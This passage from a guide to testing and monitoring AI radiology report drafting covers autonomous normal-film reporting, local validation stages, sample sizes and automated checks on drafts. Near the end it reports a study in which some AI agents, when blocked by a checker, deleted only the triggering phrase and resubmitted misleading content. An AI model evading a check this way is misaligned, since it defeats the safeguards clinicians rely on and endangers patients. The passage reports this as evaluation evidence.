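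*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine use of software that can abstain. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and identified 1.5% as highly suspicious. It gave no prediction for the remaining 42%, which radiologists read in the usual way.

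The tags also changed how radiologists worked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a normal tag and 30 seconds on those without a prediction. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. If a report-drafting system abstains mainly on difficult films, radiologists will learn that a blank report means a difficult film, and they may read films with drafts too quickly.

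### Reports that no radiologist reads

Some products now depart from the rule that a person must sign every report. Oxipit's ChestLink, launched in 2022, reports chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Sectra, a medical imaging company that completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, says in *Oxipit* that ChestLink was the first product with a European Class IIb certificate for autonomous chest X-ray analysis.

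Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes introducing autonomous reporting in stages. The software first runs on a hospital's old films, then staff check its preliminary reports on live cases, and only then does it report alone. Before certification, ChestLink processed more than 500,000 films in supervised pilots with "zero clinically relevant errors", according to Oxipit. The company also gives a sensitivity of 99%, so the claim depends on its judgement that none of the missed abnormalities was clinically relevant.

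In September 2026, Vara received a Class IIb certificate for breast screening, the first for AI that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. At least one radiologist must read every examination that the software doesn't clear, according to the company's announcement, which VI Partners reposted as *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026). Many European programmes use two readers, so a programme that adopts the system should decide separately whether two radiologists will still read each remaining examination.

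Two further studies help estimate the risk to a patient whose film nobody reads. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink on past films from four Danish hospitals. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another product, Annalise CXR, silently at five NHS hospital sites for a year. The table also includes the Dutch results at the strict threshold, a Moscow screening study from the review by Vasilev and colleagues, and the German breast study. The last column gives the number of misses divided by the number of films the software classified as normal.

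| Setting | Films called normal | Share of all films | Known misses | Misses per film called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 130 of 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 abnormal, 1 of them critical | 1 in 13 (critical: 1 in 130) |
| Dutch hospitals | 314 of 1,670 | 18.8% | 4 urgent | 1 in 79 |
| NHS hospitals | 12,422 of 63,083 | 19.7% | 31 clinically significant | 1 in 401 |
| Moscow screening | 315,491 of 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 abnormal | 1 in 1,088 |
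| German breast screening | 262,055 of 461,818 | 56.7% | 45 cancers | 1 in 5,823 |

These rates can't be used to rank the products, because the patients and the definitions of a miss differ. The Danish count of abnormal films, for example, includes minor changes. Some published miss rates also look lower because they use a larger denominator. Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05% of all 63,083 films, including those the software would have sent to a radiologist. Among the films the software called normal, the rate was 0.25%.

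Vasilev and colleagues list the proportion of films sorted automatically as 28% for the Danish system and 53% for the Dutch one, but these are proportions of the normal films, not of all films. The reviewers work for Moscow's health department and favour adoption, and Vasilev also led the Moscow study. Their table shows no false alarms among the 315,201 normal films in that study, a result unusual enough to warrant a close look at how the team decided which films were normal.

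### Whether the evidence supports unsigned reports

The case for autonomous reporting starts with the findings that radiologists miss. In the Danish study, the software flagged 99.8% of critical films, while radiologists' reports identified 93.5%. But it did so by flagging nearly everything, including 309 of the 429 normal films. The result supports using the software to clear a small group of obviously normal films, but it doesn't show that the software reads better than a radiologist.

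Speed is the other main argument. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK were waiting more than 30 days for a report. For a patient in that queue, an immediate report with a small risk of error may be safer than a late one. But normal films are quick to read, so reporting them automatically saves a smaller share of reading time than their share of all films. In the German AI group, 59% of examinations had a normal tag but, judging by average reading times, took up only about 46% of reading time.

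The German study also supports Vara's new use less strongly than its size suggests. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the study tested AI as an aid to two radiologists, who could choose whether to use it. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the main analysis. But most of this benefit probably came from a separate alert that prompted radiologists to look again at suspicious examinations. The alert led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while only 20 cancers in the AI group came from examinations tagged normal.

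The 45 known misses are a minimum, because the study could count only cancers that radiologists found. Counting cancers that appear between screening rounds will take two to three years of follow-up. The tags may also have made radiologists less watchful. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of them used the AI viewer, compared with 2.3 when neither did. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomised, but the difference is a reason to check some cleared examinations without showing the tag.

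Nash and colleagues raise practical objections to letting software report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Doctors have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, especially for older patients and those who have had surgery. Once radiologists stop reading these films, the hospital can no longer compare their reports with the software's, so someone has to re-read a random sample. Radiologists would have a harder caseload, and trainees would see fewer normal films. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. UK rules also require a human to sign reports, so a hospital there can't decide on its own to issue them unsigned.

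Vara uses a monitoring system called ATMON to respond to changes in performance. It tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests), and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the signals move outside set limits. This is a useful model for enforcing scope because the permission to work alone ends automatically. However, ATMON can't react to a missed cancer until someone finds it. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately.

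The evidence supports, at most, issuing unsigned reports from a product that identifies clearly normal examinations, in a population where researchers have measured how often it misses abnormalities. It doesn't support sending out AI-written drafts unsigned. A product that clears normal films can use the same fixed wording each time and leave difficult cases to people, whereas a report generator has to describe the difficult cases too. Louis Plesner, who led the Danish study, said in an RSNA press release that AI is effective at identifying normal chest X-rays but shouldn't make diagnoses autonomously.

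### Why ultrasound needs a narrower scope

A hospital shouldn't assume that results from chest X-rays apply to other examinations. In ultrasound, for example, the sonographer moves a probe over the body and chooses which images to save. If the probe never passes over a tumour, no saved image will show it, and neither the model nor a radiologist who later checks the draft can find it.

Most of the studies in Elnaeem's October 2026 review do not measure the accuracy of a finished report. In one, AI guided eight nurses with no ultrasound experience as they scanned the hearts of 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, but only 57.5% good enough to assess the size of the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. The study did not test whether anyone reached the right diagnosis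 from the images.

The evidence is stronger for breast ultrasound. In one study, 15 doctors assessed 900 breast lesions with and without AI. With AI, their average score for telling cancers from harmless lesions rose from 0.83 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a prospective study of 757 breast masses, another system correctly cleared 74% of harmless masses, compared with 54% for radiologists, without missing more cancers. Both studies covered only lesions that someone had already found and imaged, so they don't show how often a full report would omit a lesion.

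Elnaeem screened the literature alone and chose sources selectively, so the review may have missed relevant studies. Meanwhile, the FDA cleared DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound in July 2026, which automates lesion detection, characterisation and reporting, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026). Clearance for breast examinations gives a hospital no basis for using the product for liver or pregnancy scans.

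For general ultrasound, a hospital can start with tasks that a person can check against a written source. Kazemzadeh and Naderi suggest importing measurements from the sonographer's worksheet, recording the side (left or right), and flagging missing parts of the report. The sonographer should confirm these while the patient is still in the room and can be scanned again.

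## Testing in the hospital before drafts are used in care

A hospital needs to know how the system performs on its own patients before it can set sensible limits on drafting. The maker's figures come from other hospitals, with different scanners, patients and reporting habits. Local testing starts with past films, where a mistake can't hurt anyone, and moves in stages towards live care. This testing is in addition to any clinical confirmation a regulator asks for, such as the steps the FDA has proposed.

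### Why a maker's results may not hold

Radiology AI usually loses some accuracy at a new site. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which 81% of published tests on outside data showed a decline. In about a quarter, the area under the curve (AUC) fell by at least 0.10. AUC measures how well a model separates patients with a disease from those without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several chest X-ray models across public datasets. The size of the drop depended more on the pair of datasets than on the model, so even a good product still needs to be tested.

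Some recent models have done better at new institutions. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, models lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC at other institutions. But AUC ignores the cut-off at which software declares a disease present, and the comparison of public datasets found much sharper falls in a score that depends on it. The cut-off matters because a draft has to state whether there is a pneumothorax. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a report generator that beat earlier models on data from institutions left out of its training. This is encouraging, but a model can outperform others at a new hospital and still make too many errors there.

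A change in the mix of patients can make a larger share of a model's positive reports wrong, even if the model reads each film as well as before. Suppose it detects 90% of pneumothoraces and wrongly reports a pneumothorax in 2% of films without one. About 70% of its positive reports are correct if 5% of patients have a pneumothorax, but only about 18% are correct if 0.5% do.

Report generators can also repeat stock text. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* reports that when an older type of generator was moved from one American dataset to another, 569 of its 575 reports were exact copies of another report in the batch. MedGemma, a newer model, produced 381 such copies on the same films. Copies aren't always wrong, since many normal films can share a report, but they are quick to count and a high number is a reason to look closer. Fan and colleagues found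 that their model did badly at the Chinese hospital mainly because it misread the images. When they gave it the diagnoses from the radiologists' reports, its agreement on disease labels rose to 0.462, close to its score on public data.

### Four stages, with limits set in advance

In a letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025) says some institutions test AI in three phases over about three to six months. They start with cases whose answers they know, go on to a limited trial with everyday patients, and then release the system to all users. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also want a period of shadow deployment before any user sees the output. Together these make four stages:

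| Stage | What the hospital measures | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Critical errors in drafts and in the original reports on the same films | A draft error rate above the agreed limit, or repeated misses of one dangerous finding |
| Shadow deployment | The same errors on live cases, plus late, missing or misdirected drafts | Clearly more errors than on past cases, or any draft attached to the wrong patient |
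| Small group of users | Critical errors in signed reports with and without drafts, edits and reporting time | More errors in signed reports than the agreed margin allows, even if reporting is faster |
| Wider release | The same measures at each new site | A site exceeding a limit that earlier sites met |

The team needs to write down the limits and definitions before it sees any results. In the Seoul study by Lim and colleagues, serious misses were more common in MedGemma's drafts (16.8%) than in the radiologists' reports (13.9%). When the count also included significant misses that the raters considered understandable, the figures were 27.9% for MedGemma and 30.3% for the radiologists. MedGemma was worse by the first definition and about equal by the second, so a team that chose its definition afterwards could have justified either using MedGemma or rejecting it.

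The break-even formula gives a starting point for the limit on the share of drafts that are faulty. If 3% of the hospital's existing reports contain a critical error and reviewers correct half of all faulty drafts, signed reports get no worse if up to 6% of drafts are faulty. The hospital measures the error rates of existing reports and drafts in the first stage. The share of faulty drafts that reviewers correct is a guess until radiologists start using drafts, so the hospital should choose a cautiously low figure.

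### Testing on past cases

The hospital takes films it has already reported and runs them through the exact version of the system it plans to use, with the same earlier images and clinical details the system would receive in live use. Lim and colleagues' blinded comparison is a useful model for this test. They started with 1,037 emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day, and kept nearly all those with fever or breathing symptoms. The researchers could check individual findings against the CT scan instead of assuming the original report was correct.

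Patients who need a CT scan are sicker than average, though, and two-thirds of these X-rays were abnormal. To measure its everyday error rate, a hospital should draw its main sample at random from recent X-rays within the system's scope, and keep the X-rays paired with CT scans as an extra test.

People should count the errors in the drafts. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) points out that automated scores can change when the reference report describes the same findings in a different style. A low score at a new hospital might therefore mean only that its radiologists write differently.

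The judges should be radiologists who are qualified to report that type of examination and have no stake in the purchase. They should not rate their own reports or know which reports the AI wrote. Two should read each film independently, with a third to settle disagreements, because even careful judges differ. In the Northwestern study, the raters agreed unanimously on clinical accuracy for only 61.4% of reports. A treating doctor can help decide whether an error would have changed the patient's care. The maker can fix technical faults but shouldn't decide what counts as a critical error.

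### How many reports a test needs

Suppose reviewers check n reports and find no critical errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no errors in 600 reports, they can rule out an error rate above 0.5%. One error among the 600 raises that bound to about 0.8%. These bounds assume a random sample and reviewers who spot every error. If reviewers spot only 80% of errors, 600 reports with no errors found rule out a rate above about 0.6%.

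This calculation suits errors that should almost never happen, such as attaching a draft to the wrong patient. It is less useful for critical errors as a whole, because radiologists make them too. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of 600 clean reports in a row is less than one in 80 million. The hospital has to compare two groups instead, and the number of reports it needs in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

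Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 3% and 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 750 reports per group.

Detecting smaller differences requires far more cases. Aidoc's preliminary review of its First Read system covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Reviewers who didn't know which reports had used AI found discrepancies in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports with First Read and 4.8% without it. These are the maker's own figures, but they are realistic enough for planning.

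| Question | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| Is the rate of a very rare error below 0.5%, if reviewers find none? | 600 |
| Is the error rate 3% or 6%? | 750 per group |
| Is it 3.3% or 4.8%, as in Aidoc's review? | 2,700 per group |
| Do drafts add less than one percentage point to a 3% rate? | 4,600 per group |

The last row matters most for safety. A test can find "no significant difference" just because it is small. It is better to agree on the largest acceptable increase, then require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to fall below it. All the figures for two groups are calculated as if each report were independent. But reports by the same radiologist tend to share strengths and mistakes, so 4,600 reports from three radiologists are weaker evidence than 4,600 from thirty.

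### Rare findings and subgroups

A random sample provides almost no information about rare emergencies. At Northwestern, 33 of 97,651 films (about one in 3,000) showed an unexpected pneumothorax that led to a call to the treating team, so a random set of 600 films would probably contain no such case.

The hospital therefore needs enriched test sets, collections of past films chosen because they show a particular finding. For chest X-rays, it should build separate sets for pneumothorax, misplaced tubes and lines, free air under the diaphragm and suspected cancer. If the model misses none of 60 pneumothoraces, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate below 5%. Each set also needs films without the finding, including some with lookalikes, such as a skin fold that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. Otherwise a model that reported a pneumothorax on every film would pass. The team should report these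 results separately from those of the random sample, because combining them would distort the overall error rate.

The hospital needs to test each subgroup in the same way. The American College of Radiology recommends tracking errors by demographic group and by whether the patient is an inpatient, an outpatient or in the emergency department. For chest X-rays, a hospital should also track errors by make of scanner, for bedside films and for patients who have had chest surgery. If only 60 films come from one group, the true error rate in that group could still be as high as 5% even if the test finds no errors. The hospital can then collect more films or decide not to use the system for that group.

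The hospital should also test the model on images that probably differ from those it was trained on. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* calls for testing AI systems on images with severe metal artefacts and on anatomy unlike that in the training data before they affect care. For some of these images, the system should produce no draft.

### Shadow deployment

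The system version should stay fixed throughout a shadow deployment, or silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, notes that they can expose failures that a test on past cases can't. For example, an archive already holds every earlier film, but on a live case the earlier film may arrive after the model has written its draft.

Radiologists can't check every hidden draft, but software can compare each one with the signed report. Radiologists then review a sample of the cases where the two agree and a sample where they differ. *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026) includes an interview in which Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes this method. Suppose 9,000 drafts agree with the signed report and 1,000 don't. If reviewers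 find critical errors in 1% of the first sample and 20% of the second, the estimate is 90 + 200 = 290 drafts with critical errors, or 2.9% of all 10,000. Checking only the disagreements would miss the 90 cases where the draft and the radiologist probably made the same mistake.

Northwestern used a shadow deployment to test adding alerts for unexpected pneumothorax when some radiologists were already using drafts. From February to April 2024, software searched the AI drafts of 97,651 films for a pneumothorax that needed immediate attention. It flagged 78 films, about one a day, and the radiologist's report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. The software flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the team's criteria and had led to a call, for a sensitivity of 72.7%. With only 33 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to 85%.

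The drafts for the nine missed cases reported no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain. Six flagged films led to calls even though they didn't meet the criteria, because the patient's location and earlier imaging results had reached the record system late.

The software's alerts were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. A preliminary reading missed one patient's large pneumothorax, and the patient went home from the emergency department. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. The software had detected the pneumothorax, but nobody treating the patient could see the alert. Before a shadow deployment starts, a hospital should therefore appoint someone outside the treating team to check hidden critical findings soon after each report and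 to call if the report missed one.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow deployment in the NHS. Its results helped staff choose settings and prepare the safety case, the document explaining why a system is considered safe enough to use. Such tests are also called silent trials, but the term has no standard meaning. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies and no formal guidelines for running them. If a hospital hears that a product has passed a silent trial, it should ask which errors the team counted and who checked them.

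### A small group of users

Nobody sees the drafts in a shadow deployment, so the hospital can't tell whether radiologists would catch mistakes in them. In the third stage, a few radiologists use drafts in care, and the hospital compares their signed reports with reports written without drafts.

The group may find that only some functions are safe enough. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), 22 radiologists tried a text-based system on ten tasks. They reported no critical errors in six tasks, including translation and language correction. Three of the 16 who used it to write conclusions reported at least one critical error. On that evidence, a hospital could continue with translation and stop conclusion writing. However, the study counted only errors that users noticed, so the lack of reported critical errors doesn't prove that those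 six tasks were safe.

Time savings also vary from person to person. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists each reported 50 films with and without suggested text. Writing time fell by 7.8% on average, which could have been chance, but by up to 27% for radiologists who accepted more suggestions. A fast user may be good at judging drafts or may be accepting too many suggestions, so the hospital needs to measure errors as well as speed.

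### What Northwestern found in live use

Northwestern introduced drafts to a limited set of radiologists, by location and department. Huang and colleagues followed the use of these drafts from November 2023 to April 2024 and published the results in JAMA Network Open in June 2025. They compared 11,980 reports written with drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written just before they started using drafts. They matched the two sets by whether the film showed the chest, as 82% of the films did.

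The mean documentation time was 159.8 seconds with drafts and 189.2 seconds without, a difference of 29.4 seconds. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be as little as 8 seconds or as much as 51. The saving remained when the researchers removed any one radiologist from the analysis. A control group of colleagues who didn't use drafts showed no clear change over the same period, so a general speed-up in the department is a less likely explanation.

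The researchers reported a total saving of just over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds per report. Multiplying 29.4 seconds by 11,980 reports gives about 98 hours. The gap probably arises because the statistical model adjusts for differences between radiologists, some of whom wrote far more reports than others. A department planning its staffing should use the lower figure.

Radiologists rated the quality of 800 of the reports without knowing who had written them or whether the writer had used a draft. Half were reports on chest films, and half of each type had been written with a draft. The raters found no significant difference in clinical accuracy between reports written with and without drafts. Radiologists later attached an addendum to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones.

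These results support a modest time saving, but they are weaker evidence of safety. Radiologists chose whether to open the template with the draft. If they skipped drafts that looked wrong, those films would have dropped out of the comparison, making drafts look faster and safer than they are. Only 12 radiologists read the chest films, and 15 read the others. People who choose a new tool may also like it more, or check it more carefully, than colleagues who get it later.

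The study was also too small to detect rare harm. With 400 reports in each group, a simple count of critical errors would have had only about a 54% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%. The addendum data are compatible with a rate anywhere from half to twice the earlier one, and confirming a doubling would take about 18,000 reports per group. Addenda also record only errors that somebody noticed and corrected. Only 0.13% of the earlier reports had addenda, whereas reviewers in the MAIRA-X study found critical errors in 3.0% of radiologists' original reports.

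A hospital can improve on this design by having software decide at random which films get a draft. The hospital should then count every film in its assigned group, even if the radiologist ignored the draft. Bai and colleagues instead accounted for differences between films by having two junior radiologists report each patient's X-ray, one with a draft and one without. The reports written with drafts got higher quality scores. This comparison is fairer, but it covered only 296 patients. Even if none of their reports had contained a critical error, the true rate of such errors could have been as high as 1%.

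### Wider release

The hospital should add one site or department at a time and start each with a short shadow deployment, because a new site can have different scanners and patients. The first users' results may not apply to later users, who may be less interested in the tool or have less time to check its drafts. At each new site, radiologists should therefore report some films without drafts for comparison.

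Someone must also be able to switch drafting off quickly. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer* recommends exit criteria, thresholds agreed in advance at which a hospital withdraws a tool. The American College of Radiology suggests suspending access or returning to an earlier version when patient safety is at risk, then evaluating the tool again before full use resumes. The old templates should stay in place so that radiologists can report without drafts at short notice.

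Most hospitals will not have the 4,600 reports per group needed to rule out a one-point rise in critical errors before wider release. They can pool results with other hospitals that use the same version, or release the system under a provisional limit and keep sampling signed reports until they have enough.

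## Automated checks on the draft

Local testing measures how often a system's drafts are wrong, but it doesn't identify the wrong ones in daily use. Software can check each draft before the radiologist sees it, or check the edited report just before signature. An early check can keep a bad draft from reaching the radiologist, and a late one also covers mistakes the radiologist makes while editing.

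| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What can happen to a draft that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The draft, the request and the patient's details | The broken rule and the words that broke it | The software withholds it or highlights the words |
| Image classifier | The image and the draft | The findings on which they disagree | The software withholds it or asks the radiologist to look again |
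| Language model | The draft and sometimes the patient's record | A suspected contradiction, with a reason | The software highlights the sentence or returns the draft for rewriting |

*CogRad* (2026) describes a system that scores each sentence of its draft against the image. If any sentence scores below 0.5, the system re-examines the image and rewrites the whole report. The new draft may pass because it is correct, or only because its wording no longer triggers the check. The hospital should therefore keep the failed draft and tell the radiologist that an earlier version failed.

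### Fixed rules

A rule compares the draft with information the hospital already has. It can flag a right knee when the request was for the left, a prostate in a woman's report, an empty impression, or a nodule that measures 5 mm in the findings and 5 cm in the impression. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they work poorly on free text.

*Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found wrong-side errors in 1.2% of 10,000 real X-ray reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. The study tested several detection methods on 1,804 reports from a branch not used to write the rules, and 18 of those reports had an error.

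| Method | Errors found, of 18 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 10 | 2 |
| Rules adapted to radiologists' writing habits | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4o extracts body parts and sides, then rules compare them | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 16 | 57 |

On an artificial test set where half the reports had a planted error, 98% of GPT-4o's flags were correct, compared with only 22% on real reports. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor how common errors were in the vendor's test data.

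Rules that check for left-right errors are less useful for chest X-rays because the request often doesn't name a side. When it doesn't, a draft that puts fluid on the wrong side throughout will pass.

### RadCLARE and errors of wording

RadCLARE (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) combines rules with a small language model to find semantic errors in radiology reports, such as misspellings, wrong units and organs that don't match the patient's sex. The model, trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports, looks for words that don't fit their context, such as "left lung business" for "left lung upper lobe", which sound alike in Chinese. The software also checks pairs of terms against a database of valid and invalid combinations. A few seconds after a radiologist submits a report, a pop-up shows any suspected errors with suggested corrections, but the software doesn't change the text itself.

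Radiologists found 506 errors in a sample of 1,000 reports. RadCLARE detected 437 of them (86.4%) and wrongly flagged 58 reports. It did worst on side confusion, detecting 27 of 35 such errors. After the hospital in Wuhan introduced the software, the error rate in finished reports fell from 4.19% to 0.85%.

That drop was almost entirely in spelling mistakes, which fell from 4.13% to 0.87%, while side errors fell from 0.06% to 0.02%. Radiologists wrote all these reports, and an AI system is unlikely to make many typing mistakes, so a hospital shouldn't expect a similar improvement in AI drafts. The study also had no control group. The team couldn't review all the reports by hand, so the before-and-after counts probably come largely from RadCLARE's own detections.

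The sample came from the year before the launch, but its error rate was about twelve times the 4.19% reported for that year. Either the sample had unusually many errors or the team counted them differently. In both cases, the share of flags that were correct in the sample (88.3%) may not hold in daily use.

### A second reading of the image

RadCLARE does not cover errors in interpreting the image, and no check of the text alone can find an omission. To find one, software has to compare the draft with a separate reading of the image.

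An Oxford team tested this idea in 2024. Warr, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Control for Radiology Report Generation Models via Auxiliary Auditing Components*, built a report generator and five separate image classifiers, one for each of five conditions. A labelling program turned each draft into yes-or-no answers, such as "pleural effusion: yes". A draft passed the check for a condition if:

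draft's answer = classifier's answer, and classifier's confidence ≥ t

The team scored drafts out of 100 with F1, which combines the share of real findings a draft reports with the share of its reported findings that are real. Drafts averaged 46.8 overall, and those that agreed with the classifier averaged 54.3. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.8 raised the average to 58.4, but only 30 to 65% of drafts then passed, depending on the condition. The check did not help with consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The generator and the classifier were both poor at recognising it, and the score rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 with the basic check and fell to 1.6 with the stricter one.

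The argument for this design assumes the two models make mistakes independently. If each is wrong on 10% of films, both are then wrong on only 1% (0.10 × 0.10). But the Oxford team trained both on the same X-rays, and faint abnormalities are hard for any model to detect. If the classifier is wrong on half the films where the draft is wrong, 5% of all drafts will be wrong and still pass the check.

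*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) tested a small language model that compared reports with an image classifier's scores for nine findings. The model judged correctly whether the report and scores agreed in 98.5% of 524 test pairs, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules. The rules did just as well when a report omitted or denied a finding with a high score, but they did worse with wording such as "possible effusion". The researchers paired reports with scores from other patients, and no test case targeted pneumothorax. The result supports using a language model to compare text with scores, but it doesn't show whether the scores are right.

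Two studies of real scans show how much the results of an automated check depend on what the software checks for. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* compared AI readings of 1,534 heart CT scans with the reports, checking only for blood clots in the lungs. The AI and the report disagreed on 17 scans. A second reading confirmed a clot in 12 of these, including 10 that the original radiologists had missed. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared the presence, number, size and location of nodules. The AI and the report disagreed on 546 of 650 scans, and the reviewing radiologist agreed with the report in all but two. A hospital should start with a few dangerous findings and a simple question about each, such as whether there is a pneumothorax.

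Another approach checks each finding in the draft, and its location, against the image, as in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025). This can catch findings that the image doesn't support but, like linking sentences to evidence, it can't reveal findings that the draft leaves out.

### A second language model

A language model can catch contradictions that no one has written a rule for, such as findings that describe a fracture and an impression that excludes one. Its accuracy varies widely between studies. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the Qwen3 model on 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital. The model detected 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim,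 Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 with a single prompt on 1,000 American reports. The model found 12 real errors and raised 179 false alarms.

Errors were more common in the Chinese reports, at 4.6%, but the main difference was in false alarms. Qwen3 flagged about 0.5% of correct reports, compared with about 18% for o3. Wang and colleagues had chosen Qwen3 from five models by testing them on 10,000 of the same reports, which may have made its results look better than they are. They also didn't count findings that were missing from the whole report.

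Results also depend on how a hospital sets up the model. Kim and colleagues split the work into three steps: a cheap model removed headings and other irrelevant text, o3 listed possible errors, and a separate prompt to o3 reviewed that list. This setup reduced false alarms to 74 and found 14 errors. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, DeepSeek-R1 found 60.9% of errors without examples in its prompt and 84.4% with them.

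General models can also miss mistakes that a radiologist would spot immediately. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, inserted errors into 256 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors, but fewer than half of the physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. Both models are now old and the team gave them no examples, so newer models, or models given examples, may do better.

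### Rules and a language model together

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) compared rules alone with rules plus a language model. The study tested six AI agents, programs that look up records and write entries themselves, on 48 invented cases in German. The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings or updated follow-up plans. In a second version of 43 cases, one document contained misleading information, such as a transfer letter that put a pneumothorax on the wrong side.

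Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three levels of protection, making 1,638 attempts. Eleven rules checked, for example, that a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. The language model Gemma-4-31B then checked the entry against the records for overstated certainty, contradictions and omissions. If either check blocked an entry, the agent was told why and could revise it up to twice. A serious error was one that could immediately affect care.

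| Protection | Attempts with a serious error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Basic access permissions | 19.4% | None made |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| Permissions, rules and language model | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

The reduction in serious errors with rules alone could be due to chance. Together, the two checks cut them by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. About two-thirds of blocks stopped a correct entry. Half of the unnecessary blocks in the rules-only test came from one rule, which rejected any claim about status that the team had not written a check for. A hospital could find and fix such a rule during shadow deployment.

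Blocking an entry didn't always lead the agent to correct it. In 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block, a serious error remained. Sometimes the agent deleted only the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. Even with both checks, 17.4% of attempts at the misleading cases ended in a serious error. The agents had usually opened the misleading document and often cited it, so an entry could cite a valid source and still be wrong.

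These agents worked from text, so their error rates don't apply to drafts written from images. The study is still a warning against letting software correct a draft and pass it on without telling the radiologist.

### When the checker shares the drafter's mistakes

A checker built on the same model as the drafter may miss the same errors. Eminovic and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured their own text. In their study, Gemma-4-31B checked entries by several agents, including one that also ran on Gemma. Replacing the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed that agent's serious error rate by −2.1 percentage points (confidence interval −10.0 to 5.9). This estimate is too imprecise to show whether using the same model for both tasks was a problem. Across the two agents tested with Claude as the checker, the larger model did not reduce errors.

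A hospital can measure how many of the drafting model's errors the checker misses by running the checker on drafts from local testing, where the errors are already known. Planted errors are a poor substitute because they may not resemble the ones the drafting model makes.

### True and false warnings

Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error that the checker should detect. The checker flags 80% of those drafts and, wrongly, 10% of the others. In 1,000 drafts:

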